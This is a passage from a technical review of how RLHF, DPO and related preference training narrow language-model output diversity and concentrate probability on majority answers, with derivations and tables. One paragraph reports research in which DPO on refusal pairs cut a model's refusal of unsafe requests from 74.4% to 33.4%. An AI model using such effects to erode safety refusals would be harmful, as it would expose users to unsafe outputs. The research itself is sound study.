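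Luck can also inflate a union's coverage. Guo and colleagues chose the 60% threshold so that a model guessing at random would have less than a 5% chance of passing a cluster. That is reasonable for one model, but a union over many models needs a much stricter threshold. If the chance were 5%, 14 independent guessers would together cover 51% of the clusters on average, and 187 guessers, the number of adapters in an average EvoPref archive, would cover 99.99%.

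How much this affects EvoPref's reported coverage of 82.5% depends on how the figure combines the adapters, which the paper's definition does not specify. A fair comparison could measure the combined coverage of an equal number of gradient-trained models or report the average coverage of the archive's members. Guo and colleagues have a reasonable reply, which is that their method produced over 100 models with the same amount of computation that DPO used for one. That is a practical advantage if users can be matched to the right adapter, but it is not evidence that gradient descent causes collapse.

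Slocum and colleagues apply the same formula to repeated sampling from a single model. It gives the chance of solving a maths problem at least once in $N$ attempts, where $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but many of them can be wasted on repeats. At 128 attempts, 30–40% of the solutions had already appeared.

Other measures also depend on the size of the set. Adding a response never lowers the count of distinct answers, and adding a model never lowers the hypervolume. The average distance between pairs does not automatically rise as the set grows, which is one reason to prefer it when sets differ in size.

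### How much diversity training removes

Much of the later research builds on the 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues, which compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. They found that RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar prompts but reduced diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reduction appeared both among responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on Anthropic's preference pairs, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. They compared DPO at various sampling temperatures with their own training method. This main comparison shows that more variety was possible at similar quality, but not how much variety DPO had removed, because it leaves out the model before DPO. In a smaller test with 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the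 doctor's name and the family relationship. Raising the temperature to 1.4 varied these details but also produced many strings that were not words.

A separate experiment compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after DPO. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model's probabilities less well calibrated, leaving it more confident than its accuracy justified. Calibration on factual questions is only indirect evidence about opinions, but these results show that DPO concentrated probability on one option.

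In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model further with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO, then sampled 16 responses per prompt on four test sets. The table averages their results over the test sets at a temperature of 1. Higher values mean more diversity on all three measures, and their version of the NLI measure uses only the probability of entailment.

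| Method | Embedding distance | EAD | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| PPO | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| ORPO | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| KTO | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Diversity measured by embedding distance fell about 6% with DPO and about 15% with KTO, and both were below the starting model on all four test sets. But both gained slightly on EAD on average. PPO's embedding distance was lower than the starting model's on two test sets and higher on the other two, so the paper's conclusion that every method except ORPO reduced diversity is too strong for PPO. ORPO's embedding distance was slightly higher on all four.

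These changes are small. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the starting model's embedding distance on familiar prompts from 0.07 to 0.26, a much larger change than any training method produced. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences may be small because their starting model had been trained only on instruction-following data. They give no confidence intervals for the diversity scores, so some of the differences could be noise.

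The ORPO result matters for EvoPref, which uses ORPO as its main baseline. Guo and colleagues report no diversity scores for their model before preference training, so their comparison can show that evolved adapters were more varied than ORPO's model, but not that ORPO removed any variety.

Karouzos and colleagues found much larger losses, mainly because they measured from the base model. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, from summarisation to contested questions of value, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. On average, the fully trained models kept little more than a third of the base model's embedding distance, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses to 1.8.

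Most of that loss came before preference training. In the Think models, which reason before they answer, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity. DPO removed another 4%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the Instruct models, which answer directly, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, DPO then removed 23%, and reinforcement learning removed 5%. Little diversity was left for DPO to remove in the Think models, so its smaller effect there does not mean that it is harmless.

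All of these stages used gradient descent, yet their effects on diversity ranged from a large loss to a small gain. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average, which shows that gradient descent can preserve most of it. They were also much less accurate, scoring between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Their rewards came from checkable tasks rather than human preferences, so they do not directly test preference training.

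Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the percentages. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1, so the base model might be even more varied in normal use. Also, the Instruct models were trained from the Think model after its supervised stage rather than directly from the base model, and broader training data then restored some of the variety that the Think model had lost.

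*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that supervised fine-tuning also reduced diversity, and more so in larger models. Together with the Olmo results, this suggests that studies comparing a finished assistant with its base model will overstate how much preference optimisation reduces diversity.

Standard measures such as word counts and embeddings, when used alone, may also miss a loss of variety in how stories begin and develop. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that story openings and emotional arcs (the rise and fall of feeling over a story) became less varied even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the data.

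### Variety among good answers

Some of the variety that training removes was not useful. A base model may ignore the question, drift off topic or make mistakes, and each failure can add to its diversity score. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that quality control accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. Shypula and colleagues (2025) measured diversity among high-quality outputs only and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference-tuned models retain more of it than other models.

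Suppose a base model gives 16 responses to a question. Twelve are bad in twelve different ways, and the four good ones give three different answers. After training, all 16 responses are good and give four different answers. The number of different answers across all responses falls from 15 to 4 because the bad ones are gone, but the number across good responses rises from 3 to 4.

Yet the trained model's 16 good responses contain four distinct answers, while the base model's four contain three, so the trained model's good responses are more repetitive. A user who wants several usable answers from a fixed number of samples will care more about the number of distinct good answers. The variety among the good responses is the better measure of whether the model's preferences among good answers have narrowed.

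Karouzos and colleagues measured that narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated embedding distance first over all responses and then over correct ones only. If the lost diversity consisted entirely of errors, the loss should disappear in the second calculation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On the maths tasks, 57–64% remained. On the two programming benchmarks, the figure was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

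The objection is therefore strong for programming and weak for instruction following. Even the programming result depends on the measure. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings, they found the Think model's solutions much more alike than the base model's.

Variety among correct answers can also be useful. On a set of algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time, but one model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the same procedure made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

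Losses of diversity are harder to interpret on opinion questions, because these have no answer key. The Think model lost 78% of its embedding distance on PRISM, a dataset about contested values, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell how much of that loss was of errors and how much was of legitimate views. Their NLI scores showed that the Think model's responses still contradicted one another on balance, whereas the Instruct model's did not. They could not tell whether those contradictions were different points of view or incoherence.

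A quality filter could make this problem worse. If a reward model has learned to score majority answers above minority ones, a study that used it to select good responses would discard minority answers before measuring diversity, then report their disappearance as an improvement in quality. An independent judge reduces this risk only if it recognises good arguments for views that most people reject.

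Responses can also become more alike because each one covers more views, as with the Overton model that mentions both drinks every time. Every measure that compares responses with one another would count this as a loss of diversity. To distinguish it from a real loss of views, researchers need to label the views in each response and compare the full set of views before and after training.

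## Why the training objective concentrates on few answers

Even perfect training can give almost no probability to the answers a minority prefers. Suppose the reward model captures people's preferences exactly, the language model can represent any distribution over responses, and training finds the best policy under the RLHF objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. This distribution usually differs from the mix of answers that people prefer, and the difference can be very large.

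### The odds formula

Take two responses to the same prompt and divide the optimal probability of one by that of the other. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward difference is the odds that people prefer the first response. If a share $p$ of people prefer it, then

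$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The trained odds equal the human odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, multiplied by the reference odds. The same formula holds for DPO whenever DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

The table shows the result when the reference model gives the two responses equal probability.

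| People's preferences | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 52/48 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 | Over 99.99% for the majority |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | 84/16 | 99.98/0.02 | Over 99.99% for the majority |

When beta is 1 and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. When beta is 0.1, the policy's odds are the human odds raised to the tenth power. A 70/30 split has odds of 2.33, which become about 4,800, so the model gives the less popular answer roughly once in 4,800 responses. A 51/49 split becomes only 60/40 at the same setting, so the policy exaggerates the preference but still gives both answers often.

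At a beta of 0.1, the answer preferred by any majority above about 61% gets more than 99% of the responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. The formula could produce such a figure from a modest majority, but so could other causes.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution, whichever algorithm optimises it. On this view, a model that loses its variety may have been trained correctly. The paper gives 0.001 as an example of a weak regularisation coefficient. If the reference model gave two answers equal probability, that value would turn a 50.1/49.9 split in preferences into a 98/2 split in the trained model's answers.

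The effect of beta depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the reward difference divided by beta enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. The numbers in the table assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. A developer who rescales the reward model's output before training changes the exponent even if beta stays the same.

The formula compares individual texts, but people mostly care about the opinions they express. If every wording of an opinion earns the same reward, the formula also holds for opinions, with each opinion's reference probability summed over all its wordings before the odds are calculated. If some wordings earn more than others, the policy also concentrates on the higher-reward wordings, so the same exponent can narrow both the views and the phrasing.

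*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does. This is compatible with the concentration described above and does little to protect minority preferences, because that probability can be very small. If the policy suggests tea once in 4,800 responses, a researcher who samples 16 responses has about a 0.3% chance of seeing tea.

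### The reference model's imbalance

Reference models rarely give all answers equal probability. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, 70% of people prefer coffee, and beta is 1. The trained odds are 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3, so the policy suggests coffee about 90% of the time. If the reference model instead suggests coffee 20% of the time, the policy suggests it about 37% of the time, so the bias does not always favour the majority.

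Training concentrates the policy on the more popular answer even when the reference model already matches people's preferences exactly. If the reference model suggests coffee 70% of the time and 70% of people prefer coffee, then at a beta of 1 the trained policy suggests coffee 84% of the time. Training in effect counts the same preference twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward.

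Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty, if any, would make the optimal policy match people's preferences. They replaced the KL penalty with an unknown term $R(\pi)$ that depends on a response's probability. For responses with rewards $r_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$, the objective is then to maximise $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$. At the maximum, a small increase in any of the probabilities must have the same effect, so

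$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}.$$

A policy that matches people's preferences has probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i}$, which means that $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same total for every policy, so they do not affect the optimum. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the policy's entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that this form is both necessary and sufficient. They also allow the term to vary from one response to another, as the KL penalty does, but this only adds freedom in a term that also does not affect the optimum.

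The KL penalty corresponds to $R = -\beta \log \pi + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has the required form only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every response the same probability. Any usable language model gives sentences a higher probability than gibberish, so the second condition fails, and standard RLHF does not match people's preferences even with a perfect reward model.

The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the global optimum, and that people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Xiao and colleagues require the policy to match people's preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion. The theorem also concerns penalties that work for any set of rewards, so a particular reference model could still produce a match on a particular prompt by luck.

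Tuning beta can produce such a match, but only for one prompt at a time. With a reference model that suggests coffee 20% of the time, a beta of 0.38 reproduces a 70/30 preference for coffee. A 51/49 preference would need a beta of 0.028. Since training normally uses one beta for every prompt, it cannot match both preferences.

In Xiao and colleagues' analysis, preference collapse is the limiting case in which the reference model gives one of the two responses zero probability, so no finite reward can bring that response back. They also describe a reference split of 99 to 1 as completely imbalanced, but the formula gives total collapse only at 100 to 0. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time, but 70% of people prefer tea. At a beta of 1, the policy suggests coffee 97.7% of the time, so the majority's preference nearly disappears. At a beta of 0.1, it suggests coffee only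 2% of the time.

Collapse can come from a large beta, which preserves the reference model's imbalance, or from a small one, which exaggerates the reward difference. Xiao and colleagues' main analysis covers only bias from the reference model, because they divide the rewards by beta before comparing the policy with people's preferences. They discuss bias from beta in an appendix.

The experiments are broadly consistent with the analysis. With standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, the divergence from the reward model's preferences rose from 1.53 at a beta of 0.1 to 1.98 at 0.5 and 2.23 at 1. A larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference model, whose odds between two sampled texts were often extreme. However, the comparison is not clean, because the rewards that defined the preferences were also divided by beta, so each setting had a different target.

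Training still needs the reference model. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the entropy term alone, its text did not read naturally and its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The reference model's low probabilities keep out nonsense, but they also make unusual opinions less likely, because a probability alone doesn't show why a response is unlikely.

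### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL penalty for preference collapse. The standard penalty is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's responses, whereas the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses.

The usual explanation comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. Suppose the target has two peaks and the simple distribution can have only one. Minimising the reverse KL places that peak on one of the target's, because the reverse KL is large when the simple distribution puts probability where the target has almost none. Minimising the forward KL stretches the peak over both, because the forward KL is large when the simple distribution puts almost no probability somewhere the target has some. Textbooks therefore call reverse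 KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition does not carry over to RLHF, where the KL penalty measures distance to the reference model, not to the target. The target is the optimum of the whole objective, so changing the direction of the penalty also changes the target. They argue that whether the target has several peaks depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. They find that a weak penalty tends to produce a target with a single peak, whichever direction of KL is used.

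The forward-KL optimum is easy to derive. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares the two optima for an even reference.

| People's preferences | Beta | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
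|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.1 | 59.9/40.1 | 59.6/40.4 |
| 70/30 | 1 | 70/30 | 68/32 |
| 70/30 | 0.1 | 99.98/0.02 | 94.4/5.6 |
| 70/30 | 0.01 | Under $10^{-36}$ for the minority | 99.4/0.6 |

Forward and reverse KL both concentrate probability as beta falls, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. The minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to beta under forward KL, but exponentially under reverse KL. At a beta of 0.1, if 30% of people want tea, it gets 5.6% of the suggestions under forward KL and 0.02% under reverse KL. The choice of direction therefore matters a great deal when one option has a clear majority, but little when the options are nearly tied.

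Xiao and colleagues reach a related result for f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes both directions of KL. In every case, the reference odds still multiply the trained odds, so the reference model's imbalance carries over. For members of the family other than reverse KL, a mismatch remains even when beta is 1 and the reference is even, as the 68/32 in the table shows. (Their general formula leaves out the constant corresponding to $\Lambda$, but putting it back does not remove the reference odds.)

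Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) defend the usual account with experiments in *The Choice of Divergence*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and no human preferences are involved. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. In these tests, training with the reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while the forward KL produced several. Models trained with the reverse KL could still solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before.

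Models trained without a KL penalty lost diversity in much the same way. The reverse KL penalty therefore cannot be the only cause, although it may do little to prevent the loss.

Li and colleagues' own method also changes more than the direction of the KL penalty. It applies the penalty without a reward to prompts that the original model already answers well, and a reward without the penalty to the harder ones. With no reward, both directions of KL have the same optimum, the reference model. The direction can then matter only because all the prompts share one set of weights and training does not reach the exact optimum. Their results are good evidence that rehearsing what a model already does well preserves variety, but weaker evidence about the effect of reversing the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF.

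The mode-seeking account is more convincing when the model can represent only some distributions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, restates the known result that maximising the standard objective then selects whichever of those distributions has the smallest reverse KL to the target. The textbook example of fitting a simple distribution to a target with two peaks is a case of this. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis and the textbook account can both be right, because the first concerns the target itself and the second concerns which distribution a limited model ends up with when it can't reach the target.

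Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them valid. Valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and spreads its valid answers in the same proportions as the original model. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When beta is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher, because the lost variety then counts for less than the extra five percentage points of validity.

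### Answers with equal rewards

Verifiable rewards often give many answers the same score. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential in the odds formula equals 1, so the trained odds equal the reference odds. If the reference model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering beta does not change this ratio, because beta drops out of the comparison. Forward KL gives the same result, since $\Lambda - r(y)$ is the same for both methods.

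An exact tie in human preferences means that people split 50/50. If the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time, the trained model will still suggest it 80% of the time, and more careful labelling would not change this.

Equal rewards preserve the imbalance between valid answers but do not make it worse. Dymetman proves that as beta approaches zero with binary rewards, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its invalid answers removed and its other probabilities scaled up. In his example, the probabilities of the three valid answers rise from 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. When rewards differ, only the answer with the highest reward remains in the same limit. Weak regularisation is therefore riskier with human preferences than with a checker that passes or fails each answer, at least at the exact optimum.

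Yet models trained with verifiable rewards do lose variety, often so much that, given many attempts at each problem, they solve fewer problems than the original model. Dymetman argues that this happens because real models cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so when developers lower beta to gain accuracy, they push the model towards a few answers that it can produce reliably. He supports this with a small artificial experiment, not with tests on full-sized language models.

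Another explanation concerns the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward, with no KL penalty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the current average reward. They show that

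$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each training update multiplies an outcome's advantage by its probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gains probability faster, which makes its next update larger. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises expected reward.

The equation does shift probability towards the correct answer that starts out more likely, but slowly. Suppose two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, start at 40% and 30%, and a wrong answer with a reward of 0 starts at 30%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the split between the correct ones has moved from 57/43 to 72/28. It reaches 94/6 only when the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01%.

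Some of the paper's broader claims do not follow from the equation. The argument depends on unequal rewards, although Sinha and colleagues write that it does not. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change, so a tie between good answers leads to collapse only while worse answers remain. The result also depends on the optimisation algorithm, which they deny. The natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in the model's probabilities, would remove the multiplication by $p_i$. The log-odds between two answers would then change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, and tied answers would keep their original proportions.

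Ordinary gradient updates thus cause the drift between tied answers, and this part of the analysis most supports Guo and colleagues' suspicion of gradient descent. The drift has limited relevance to RLHF because the analysis leaves out the KL penalty. A KL term pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, and for any beta above zero the only optimum is the one in the odds formula. Sinha and colleagues accept that a KL term opposes the collapse, but argue that it needs careful tuning to do so. Exact ties are also less common with a learned reward model, which gives a continuous score, than with a pass-or-fail checker.

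Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a two-dimensional grid with four regions that shared the highest reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four regions, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the same algorithm found all four. They also ran tests on reasoning puzzles and molecule design. None of the tests used human preferences, but the grid result shows that changing only the reward can make a gradient method cover several modes.

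### The same optimum for any optimiser

The results about the optimal policy hold however a developer finds it. Since the standard objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, an evolutionary algorithm that fully optimised it would reach the same policy as gradient descent. If 70% of people preferred coffee to tea, $\beta$ were 0.1 and the reference policy suggested each equally often, the evolved model would also suggest tea once in 4,800 responses.

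Without the KL penalty, evolution would do worse still, since selection on expected reward alone favours a model that always gives the highest-scoring response.

A population of adapters would not help either if it used the same objective. If an algorithm scores each adapter separately and optimises them all fully, every adapter ends up with the same distribution of answers, and between-policy diversity is zero. If it scores the average of the adapters' distributions, the adapters can differ, but the optimal average is still $\pi^*$. In the coffee example, if one of ten adapters always suggested tea, tea would rise to 10% of the population's answers, far above the optimal 0.02%, and the population's score would fall.

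The argument has two limits. First, an adapter may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, and the policies it can represent may include several local optima. Gradient descent and evolution could then settle on different optima, the possibility Guo and colleagues have in mind when they write of basins. Second, either method could stop before reaching the optimum and so keep some of the variety it started with. Xiao and colleagues discuss early stopping as a partial remedy for ordinary RLHF, but note that it cannot remove the bias entirely because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

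EvoPref changes the objective as well as the optimiser, because it uses three separate scores and an archive. Either the scores or the archive could explain a gain in coverage, so EvoPref does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. A developer could make comparable changes to the objective while still training by gradient descent.

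## What finite data and DPO's updates add

The odds formula assumes that the reward captures people's preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers have a limited number of labels, usually one per pair, and train a network in which a change made for one response also affects others.

### One label per pair

Let $h = (s_w - s_l)/\beta$ be the gap between DPO's two implicit rewards divided by beta, which is how much more training has raised the winner's log-probability than the loser's. The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. If several people label the same pair and a share $\hat p$ of them choose $y_w$, the average loss is

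$$-\hat p \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \text{lowest at} \quad h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

When 80% of the labels favour the winner and beta is 0.1, the best gap is about 13.9. If all the labels favour the winner, there is no best gap, whatever the value of beta, because the slope of the loss, $-\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, is negative however large $h$ becomes. More training therefore always widens the gap, and beta only affects how fast it grows.

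Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer coffee to tea, three independent labels will all favour coffee about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Full optimisation on a pair with unanimous labels eliminates the losing answer, which is usually the less popular one. But a single label will favour tea one time in five, and optimisation would then eliminate the majority's answer.

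They demonstrated the effect with a policy that chose among three responses. The first had beaten each of the other two once, and the second had beaten the third once. DPO moved all the probability to the first response at every value of beta they tried. In another test, the probability of a response with no wins fell to zero. They expect this second problem to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset contains many responses that appear only once or twice and never win.

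A language model has some protection, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. A thousand similar questions about drinks, each with one label, can act like a thousand labels on one question, unless the model memorises them individually, as sometimes happens. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on pairs of solutions to maths problems, and by the second pass through the data it ranked every training pair correctly. They note that developers typically make only one pass, which limits the damage.

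RLHF is also less prone to collapse. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reward models tend to underfit unanimous labels, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the separate reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO lacks.

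IPO's squared error, $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, keeps the gap $h$ finite. If one response wins a share $\hat p$ of the labels, the gap that minimises the error is $(\hat p - \frac12)/\beta$, which is at most $1/(2\beta)$. The table gives the winner's probability at this optimum for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Labels for the winner | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\beta = 1$ | IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
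|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 55% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | Over 99.99% | 57% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 99.3% |

IPO restores beta's control over the policy, although a small beta still leaves the losing response with less than 1% of the probability when the labels are unanimous. Part of IPO's advantage in the table comes only from how beta is scaled, since IPO at a beta of 0.1 gives about the same result as DPO at 0.4 when the labels are split nearly evenly.

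IPO bounds only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this does not keep the probability of either response near its reference value. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' appendix, there are three responses and the data compares only the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whether the third response has 1% of the probability or 99%.

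### How preferred responses lose probability

DPO's loss has the same freedom, and which policy training reaches depends on the updates. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w).$$

The upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser act on the same weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

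$$\eta c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities grows by $\eta c \lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. But the winner's probability falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the winner loses 1 unit of log-probability and the loser loses 3. The loss still improves because the gap grows by 2, and responses outside the pair gain the probability that these two lose. The winner's probability falls because the responses share weights. If every response had its own independently adjustable score, a step on one pair would always raise the winner's probability.

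Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. They produced it in a very simple setting, training models on one prompt at a time, each a statement to agree or disagree with in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. These figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts, taken at the lowest point of training. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run, and IPO gave similar results.

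In their explanation, a model scores tokens using vectors, and training on a pair raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the winner's vector minus the loser's. As a simplified illustration, suppose that the vector for "No" combines denial with being a one-word reply, and the vector for "Never" combines denial with frequency. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels the denial and leaves the one-word reply, which "Yes" shares.

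For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings, the vectors the network computes as it reads a text. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the winner and the loser, the score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$, which has the same form as the condition on the gradients above. They scored the pairs in a large preference dataset and trained models on groups of 512 pairs at five levels of the score. The winners' probabilities rose among the lowest-scoring pairs and fell further as the score increased. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the outcome.

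Displacement can also undo the behaviour a developer is training for. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they were similar, and the probability they lost went to compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training.

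Yan and colleagues give a different account of the same fall. They name three properties of DPO, the "3D-properties": the loser's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing losers, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. The argument rests on the slope of the loss with respect to each probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

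Once the winner is 100 times as likely as the loser, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the loser's probability as to the winner's. In an experiment on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, the winners gained probability at first and then, as predicted, lost it to other responses, in this case two that never appeared in the data.

This ratio exaggerates the imbalance. With respect to log-probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite, and Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that the token-level gradients for winners and losers are of similar size. They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their two gradients balance, but a reward corresponds to a log-probability, and DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities balance too. The winner's probability falls because the winner is similar to the loser, which they also mention.

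Their experiments on full-sized models support the idea that similarity matters. They trained Baichuan2-33B on maths solutions from different sources and recorded the average change in log-probability per token. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers to test questions. The original model earned full marks on 44.5% of the questions.

| Source of winners | Source of losers | Change for winners | Change for losers | Full marks |
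|---|---|---|---|---|
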